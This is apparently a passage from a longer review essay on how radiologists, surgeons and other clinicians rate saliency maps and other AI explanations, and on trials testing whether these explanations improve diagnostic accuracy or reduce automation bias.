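In surveys and interviews, most doctors say they want an AI's output explained, but their opinions of saliency maps are much more mixed.

### What radiologists ask for

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) from one university's hospitals. About half had no significant experience with machine learning. The respondents mainly wanted explanations so that they could trust the model. Many also wanted to check which features determined its output, or to express a degree of certainty in their own reports.

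The survey asked what would make a model explainable, and respondents could choose several answers. The senior radiologists had more than ten years of experience:

| | Senior radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions based on relevant image features** | 86% | 70% |
| **Heatmaps** | 79% | 65% |
| **Standard radiological terms and scores** | 86% | 0% |

Seniors seem more interested in heatmaps than residents (about 11 of 14, compared with about 13 of 20), but the groups are so small that the difference may be due to chance. The true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 92% for seniors and from 43 to 82% for residents.

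The difference in the last row can't be due to chance. That row refers to systems such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to describe and grade findings in the breast. Senior radiologists apparently want a model to use the same vocabulary as their reports. Oddly, no resident chose this answer, although residents learn these systems too. Ketabi and colleagues do not explain why.

Counterfactual explanations were the radiologists' least popular choice, at 33%, although the lay people in the study by Mertes and colleagues had found them more satisfying than heatmaps. The radiologists may have had little experience with counterfactual explanations.

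Some answers are hard to reconcile. Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they could not trust a model without explainability, yet most also said an unexplained model could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's output, the respondents ranked performance first, confidence second and the quality of the explanation third. Although 86% of the seniors worried about bias in the training data, only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the rest were unsure.

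### Heatmaps compared with boxes and written reports

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed people examples of explanations instead of asking about explanations in general. They describe their 33 participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Most participants (88%) agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis.

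The participants saw chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and rated eight kinds of explanation, as well as no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the nine options:

| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| **Heatmap** | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| **Bounding box** | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
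| **Written report** | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| **Bounding box and report** | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. A report with a heatmap also scored lower than a report alone, with 2.91 versus 3.24 for completeness and 2.88 versus 3.36 for use in practice.

These ratings may partly reflect the examples used. The sample heatmap, for instance, came with a diagnosis of a partly collapsed lung, while the sample box came with a diagnosis of air around the lung. A clearer X-ray or a neater heatmap might have changed the ranking.

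The box and the report also serve a different purpose from a saliency map. The box marks where the disease is supposed to be, and the report describes what the image is supposed to show, but neither has to reflect what the classifier used. In the invented hospital, a second program could draw a box around a hazy patch and describe the patch fluently while the classifier relied on the marker in the corner. The participants may have preferred this format because it resembles what a colleague would give them, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful.

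Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and across the formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Participants' own diagnoses were most often false with heatmaps, but even with the top-rated combination of box and report, 32% were false and another 20% were partly false.

### Comments on individual maps

Radiologists' comments on particular maps help explain the low ratings. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect distal myopathies, a group of genetic muscle diseases, on MRI scans. Its built-in attention mechanism produces a saliency map with each prediction. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, commented on the maps for five scans.

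Some of the seven clinicians called the maps "very broad and generic", and others called them incomplete. The maps highlighted areas outside the muscles, and one radiologist had expected the highlighting to be more symmetrical. A few comments were favourable, and one map helped tell healthy muscle from diseased. But none of the clinicians agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model itself, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

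The radiologists distrusted a network that had been right on about 95% of the scans in cross-validation. The maps may have caused more of this distrust than the network did. When Abbaspour Onari and colleagues ran a deletion test with blurring, the two removal orders had almost the same effect on the network's output, so the maps probably revealed little about how the network worked. However, the network may also have reached correct answers through features that a radiologist would reject, in which case the distrust was reasonable.

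The radiologists also disagreed about where the disease was. When each outlined the affected areas, between 0 and 84% of one map's total value fell inside the outline, depending on who drew it. Radiologists may therefore disagree about whether the same map is accurate.

Other clinicians have been more positive about heatmaps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues cite a survey by Karagoz and colleagues in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses high ratings for understandability and trust. Ratings also depend on the method used, so a low rating for one kind of heatmap is weak evidence against the others. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), specialists rated several kinds of heatmap for retinal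 scans and found a new method introduced in that study the most plausible. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, ranked in the middle overall but was competitive for some diseases.

### Where the model looked, but not what it saw

A common complaint is that a map shows which parts of the image the model used but not what it detected there or how confident its prediction is. Surgeons made this complaint in a survey by Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. All 47 participants were neurosurgeons with experience of removing pituitary tumours through the nose, an operation close to major arteries and nerves. They saw a still image from such an operation, on which an AI system had outlined the important structures.

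This system is a segmentation model, which assigns pixels to structures instead of scoring the image as a whole, as a classifier would.

The surgeons saw the outlines with five additional displays, one at a time:

- a **certainty map**, coloured by how sure the model is at each point
- a **certainty score**, which is a percentage for each structure
- a **scene similarity score**, which is a percentage for how closely the image resembles the training images
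- **nearest neighbours**, which are two similar training images
- a **saliency map** of the regions that mattered most to the model

They rated each display on five statements, three of which appear below with the mean of all five. Higher ratings are better:

| | Shows how accurate the AI is | Helps me understand how the AI works | Useful for my goals | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty map** | 4.32 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
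| **Certainty score** | 4.38 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| **Scene similarity score** | 4.11 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| **Nearest neighbours** | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| **Saliency map** | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 3.62 |

The saliency map had the lowest mean score, and it came last even for understanding how the AI works, which is its main purpose. Its mean was significantly lower than those of the two certainty displays, but not significantly lower than those of nearest neighbours and the outlines alone. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, they placed the saliency map above nearest neighbours, but not significantly above the outlines alone.

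One surgeon wrote of the saliency map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that it concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery. However, Khan and colleagues had drawn the displays by hand to illustrate each idea, so the second objection applies to their drawing and not necessarily to a real system's maps.

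The surgeons' preference for certainty may not carry over to classifiers. An outline already shows where a structure is, so a second display of location adds little, while information about certainty is new. A classifier gives a score but no location, so a saliency map adds more. The score is also some guide to certainty if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of cases with a score of 0.9 have the disease. A saliency map that the software has rescaled for display can't show certainty.

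The other half of the complaint, that a map does not show what the model saw, applies fully to classifiers. For example, a map for the glaucoma network could mark the optic disc without showing that the network relied on the size of the visible region. Mertes and colleagues point out that users have to work out for themselves why the AI focused on the marked area.

Users may interpret the same highlighted area differently. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), radiologists described the areas that occlusion maps had marked on CT scans for lung cancer. They agreed on the main radiological label for only 12% of the areas. Radiologists who see different abnormalities in the same area will probably also interpret the classifier's reasoning differently.

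*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) includes an expert's comment on a saliency map from a tool that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. For a person with Noonan syndrome, the map highlighted the area around the eyes, and the expert said that it drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. But the map marked only the region. The expert already knew about the slant and supplied it as the reason, while the network might have used the distance between the eyes or the shape of the eyelids instead.

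Explanations of models that use tabular data don't have this problem, because every feature has a name. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and nurses about a model that predicts a sudden worsening of heart failure from seven blood values rather than images. They compared three explanations of one patient's risk: a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of changes that would lower the risk, and a short rule with two thresholds. Twelve of the 15 interviewees ranked the bar chart first, and many liked the quick overview it gave.

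Each bar stands for a named blood value, so a cardiologist can check whether the model relies on a marker they also consider important. The features in a SHAP heatmap of a scan are unnamed pixels or patches, so the bar charts' popularity is not evidence that clinicians would like the heatmaps.

### Felt and actual understanding

Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues tested this in *Translating the machine* with 27 clinicians: ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. The AI outputs concerned retinal scans that can show eye damage from cancer drugs. The researchers first introduced the clinicians to basic AI concepts and realistic clinical scenarios.

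Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians' actual comprehension varied significantly across six types of output, and that the clinicians often overestimated it. Saliency maps were among the methods tested, but the review gives no separate figure for them. The finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about self-rated understanding in general, but it does not show how badly clinicians misread saliency maps.

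The heart-failure interviews had a similar result. Fourteen of the 15 interviewees said the SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction, but seven showed some confusion about it, for example about what a SHAP value is, so at least six did both. A brief explanation usually cleared up the confusion, so their final opinions may have been well founded, but a doctor reading the chart on a busy ward may have nobody to ask. Six interviewees also misread the second explanation, taking its rows for a series of measurements over time when they showed separate hypothetical cases.

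Users can also overlook which kind of explanation they are looking at. The facial tool offered both saliency maps and a display of how relevant each region of the face was. Users' ratings of the two were strongly correlated, perhaps because both were equally useful to them, but users also used the two names interchangeably in their comments and did not seem to distinguish between the displays.

Clinicians who rate a saliency map as clear may still have confidently misread it, so high scores for understandability need a separate check. A researcher could show clinicians a map, ask what the classifier would do if the marked region changed, and then run the classifier on the altered image to check their answers.

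### Who answered, and to what question

Most of these samples are small, and none is random. Khan and colleagues recruited surgeons through professional organisations and social media and offered them co-authorship. Of their participants, 70% already used AI at least once a month. Haas and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and referrals. Among Wagner and Schlippe's participants, 76% strongly agreed that they were open to new technologies, although 63% had no experience of AI-based diagnosis.

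Clinicians who volunteer for these studies are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the studies may overstate how many clinicians want explanations. Their interest also makes hostility to AI a less likely reason for the poor ratings they gave some heatmaps.

The answers are also stated preferences. In the radiology survey, respondents could choose heatmaps without giving up anything else or spending more time on each scan. When asked what they would do if a model contradicted their diagnosis, 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would analyse its explanation. The survey can't show whether they would do so with a long list of patients waiting.

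The certainty map was the most popular display in the surgical survey, but the surgeons, judging from a single still image, disagreed about whether it would help during an operation. Some thought it would help them notice where to take care near an artery, while others found it cluttered and worried that it would block their view.

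## Whether saliency maps improve clinicians' decisions

The surgeons who disagreed about the certainty map were guessing how it would affect their work. Experiments can measure such effects by counting correct diagnoses, but they need the right comparison. A clinician who sees a saliency map usually sees the AI's diagnosis as well, and the diagnosis alone can change their mind. What the map adds is therefore

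effect of the map = accuracy with advice and map − accuracy with the same advice and no map

A study can measure what a saliency map adds to a classifier's advice only if it also gives clinicians the advice without the map. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise lung cancer. Three radiologists read CT images without heatmaps and then read them again with heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the classifier was right on 99% of its test images, so if the heatmaps gave away its answers, radiologists who copied them would have reached about 99%, whatever the heatmaps highlighted. A second look at the same image can also correct mistakes, so we cannot tell how much of the 3.2-point gain came from the highlighting.

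### The same advice with and without a map

A large randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour, published in JAMA in 2023, made the right comparison. It asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They were given each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Their accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to MDedge.

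The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps. All of them first diagnosed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw three cases with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

| | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
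| **Ordinary model, prediction only** | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| **Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap** | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| **Biased model, prediction only** | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| **Biased model, prediction and heatmap** | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the ordinary model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because the two intervals overlap so much. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not significant. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss.

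One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. They resemble the corner map from the invented hospital, which faithfully exposes a shortcut. A clinician who understood the heatmaps could have disregarded the prediction, but on average the clinicians gained little from them. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. The participants were not radiologists, and because the ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, they may have mistaken a highlighted rib for a highlighted patch of lung.

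Neurosurgeons gained even less in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024). The 35 participants, more than half of them still in training, had to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans. They answered three times for each scan, first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their faithfulness tests.

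The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the saliency map. The improvement from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8-point improvement from the map was not (p = 0.35). Even with both, the neurosurgeons were not significantly more accurate than the AI, which was right on 88.0% of the scans.

The AI's predictions led the neurosurgeons to change 44 of their 759 answers, always to the AI's answer, and 36 of these changes were correct. The maps led to only 13 more changes, nine correct and four incorrect. Maps should be most valuable when the AI is wrong, as it was for 89 of the 759 answers. After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 47 of these 89 cases. The maps helped them correct three of the 47 errors, but also led them to replace two right answers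 with the AI's wrong ones.

The map always came last, so the neurosurgeons had already committed to an answer twice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. But a third look at the scan could have improved their answers even without a map. Before seeing each map, the neurosurgeons said whether they wanted an explanation. Of the 35, 23 wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans, though they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

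The main positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, a 2024 study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. One group saw the AI's output alone, and another also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images that a radiologist classifies correctly, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3).

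Both groups detected the same share of disease, 90.4%, so the gain must have come from the healthy images. The averages imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them. A heatmap may have helped by showing that the AI had flagged a healthy image because of something a radiologist would recognise as harmless, such as a blood vessel.

The average difference favoured the map in all three experiments, but only in the last was it clearly larger than chance would explain. In their 2026 review of studies of explanations for medical images, Ud Din and colleagues describe another such comparison, in which adding colour-coded saliency maps to the AI's predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

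### How the quality of the map interacts with the advice

An average effect near zero can hide maps that help in some cases and harm in others. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked for such opposing effects in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays on which an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

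Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating does not measure faithfulness. It also differs from correct advice, since a wrong diagnosis can come with a description of signs that really are in the image. The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating:

| | AI's suggestion is right | AI's suggestion is wrong |
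|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated high** | supports the right answer | makes the error convincing |
| **Explanation rated low** | casts doubt on the right answer | gives the error away |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion, or a poor map a correct one, participants did 4.9 points worse than without an explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and poor explanations helped participants notice the error. Both cases fit the earlier argument that maps help doctors catch errors only if the maps look worse when the classifier is wrong.

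Written explanations were more persuasive than maps. When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone did 6.2 points worse than those with maps alone, and 7.3 points worse than those with both. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text did 6.6 points better than those with maps. Both results would follow if participants believed text more readily. They did prefer text, and they thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

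Combining maps with text worked best when correct suggestions came with good explanations and incorrect suggestions with poor ones. In those cases, the combination beat text alone by 7.1 points and maps alone by 4.5. Participants may have been able to check the text against the marked region. They spent 43 seconds per X-ray with the combination, compared with 40 with maps alone and 36 with no explanation.

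The format of the text also matters. *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report, describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, although doctors routinely use such lists.

Another randomised experiment compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays to 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. One group saw boxes around the regions the AI's diagnosis was based on, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the example image. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time respectively, a difference that could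 be due to chance.

Radiologists made both the boxes and the comparisons by hand, and no group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment does not measure what a computed saliency map adds. It does show that marking a location can affect readers, because physicians accepted both correct and incorrect advice faster when it came with boxes. This saves time when the advice is right but is dangerous when it is wrong. The physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not reveal this effect.

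### More detailed explanations and live use

Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location to a more elaborate map with confidence information. Compared with the simplest AI-only version, the added detail lowered diagnostic accuracy and made the output harder to understand, but did not significantly change trust. A map of the tumour's location need not show what the classifier used, so this result concerns the amount of information on the screen more than the faithfulness of saliency maps.

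Clinicians in an experiment also know that someone is testing their use of the AI. In a hospital, they may look at its output only briefly. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a 2020 study in which Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work, as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but according to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

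This result may have arisen because the physicians ignored the AI, or because they had already reached the same diagnosis from the X-ray and the patient's symptoms. The study had no group that saw predictions alone, so it can't show whether the heatmaps increased or reduced the AI's influence. In another live study, on narrowed neck arteries, AI with real-time explanations improved diagnosis at three centres. Here too, the improvement came from the whole system and not necessarily from its explanations.

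### The 2026 systematic review

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image AI. They found 51 studies with 861 participants. The median study had only ten, and Ud Din and colleagues judged just eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias. The table shows the direction of the results in studies that measured an outcome directly:

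| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Trust or confidence** | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Diagnostic decisions** | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **Practical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians** | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safety when the AI may be wrong** | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The encouraging results in the row for diagnostic decisions mix the effects of explanations with those of predictions. The review counts the neurosurgeon study as positive, although nearly all of the gain came before anyone saw a saliency map. Studies that compare unaided clinicians with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation can produce a positive result even if the explanation doesn't help.

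The total of 861 also overstates how many clinicians took part, because it includes the 118 people in the counterfactual study by Mertes and colleagues, nearly all of them lay people. Without the lay people, the total is about 750. That study is also one of the eight with a low risk of bias. Of the other seven, only the neurosurgeon and breast-cancer studies seem to have measured how adding an explanation changed diagnoses. The rest relied on ratings, tested comprehension or, in the case of the emergency department study, evaluated the whole system.

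The review's references omit some of the most informative experiments, including the Michigan trial and Kayser and colleagues' study, both of which separated correct advice from incorrect advice. Counting positive studies also gives a survey of ten people the same weight as an experiment with dozens. Ud Din and colleagues did not combine the results statistically because the tasks, explanations and measures differed too much.

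Saliency maps and related methods featured in 37 of the 51 studies, but both positive safety results came from other types of explanation. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an overlay on the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because they make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heatmap lets them look passively at a marked area.

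Studies of prostate MRI fit this account. In one, ten radiologists rated saliency maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found no improvement in lesion detection. In a third study, seven readers understood and scored the scans better with an interactive system that explained its output through clinical concepts. The studies had different designs and very small groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. The broader case for examples over saliency maps is also weaker than the review implies, because the strongest evidence for it comes from an experiment by Mertes and colleagues with lay people.

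### Automation bias and other explanations

One explanation for the poor safety results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by treating a healthy patient because the AI reports pneumonia, and an error of omission by missing a fracture because the AI reports nothing.

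Rainey and colleagues tested 40 radiographers and 54 students on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Because participants saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, the study measured the effect of a heatmap alone and couldn't measure the effect of adding one to a diagnosis.

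A map could reduce automation bias if it prompted clinicians to check the AI's answer. In the largest randomised comparison in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical information reduced their reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment separately because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In a study of ten clinicians, participants followed the AI 86% of the time, whatever kind of explanation they saw, even though the researchers had deliberately made some of its predictions wrong.

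Clinicians may not examine an explanation more closely when they most need to. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians treated mannequins in a simulated intensive care unit and received AI recommendations for drugs and fluids, some unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not look at the explanations more when the recommendation was unsafe. The recommendations concerned treatment, so radiologists reading an image may behave differently.

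Automation bias does not explain all of the doctors' errors in the neurosurgeon study. They initially disagreed with the AI on 144 answers. The AI was right in 94 of these cases, but the doctors switched to its answer in only 36 and kept their own wrong answer in the other 58. In the remaining 50 cases the doctors were right, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in eight. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice.

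Jin and colleagues blame the content of the maps, which gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that might have exposed a wrong prediction. The surgeons likewise complained that a map shows which part of the image the model used but not which features it detected there. If a map marks the tumour for both grades, it doesn't help a neurosurgeon tell which grade is right.

These explanations imply different remedies. If clinicians accept advice too readily, the software could have them enter their own diagnosis before it shows the AI's. If the map lacks the necessary information, that won't help, and developers would have to add information, such as the features that distinguish the two grades. The Michigan trial fits either explanation, since its clinicians may have overlooked the highlighted bones or not known what they meant.

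### Why some readers benefit and others don't

Expertise may affect whether explanations help. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who didn't specialize in reading X-rays, but didn't significantly improve those of specialists. A non-specialist may overlook a small abnormality until a correct map highlights it, while a radiologist has probably seen it already. But the radiologists who looked for lung lesions did benefit from heatmaps, so expertise can't be the only factor.

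In the experiment with boxes and example images, the effect also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than example images did only if the stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only if it was low.

Individual differences can be large even among people who do the same job. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants used a prototype model, which compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. Its explanations combine these training images with heatmaps, so the results do not apply directly to ordinary saliency maps.

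Each clinician estimated fetal age from 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and its explanation. The average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the estimate, and then to 14.3 days with the explanation, but the second improvement was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. The clinicians had no training in estimating age by eye, because in practice they measure the fetus.

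Nicolson and colleagues measured the model's influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the clinician then changes the estimate to 213, the clinician has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's prediction, so the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 without explanations. With explanations it was 0.71, but the difference was not significant.

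But some clinicians' agreement with the model changed a great deal. One agreed with it on 49% of the images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both rounds. Some clinicians' estimates improved when they saw the explanations, while others' got worse.

Changes in agreement don't show whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times, so Nicolson and colleagues called reliance appropriate if a clinician followed the model when it was more accurate than they were, or didn't follow it when it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, clinicians wrongly ignored the model more than twice as often as they wrongly followed it.

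Clinicians in the ultrasound study who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error), although the correlation is uncertain with only ten clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues cite the eye-tracking study for a different finding, that physicians' ratings of usefulness did not match the explanations' influence on their prescriptions. The two studies measured different things, and an explanation can influence a decision without improving it.

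Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's explanations did not match their own way of judging an image. One clinician called the explanations very confusing, while another said they had improved their trust and understanding. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its stated reasons overlapped with their own, but the correlation was only 0.087, which is weak support for the idea that mismatched explanations reduce trust.

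Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they recorded before showing the explanations, including age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital that wanted to show explanations only to staff who benefit would therefore have to measure each person's accuracy with and without them.
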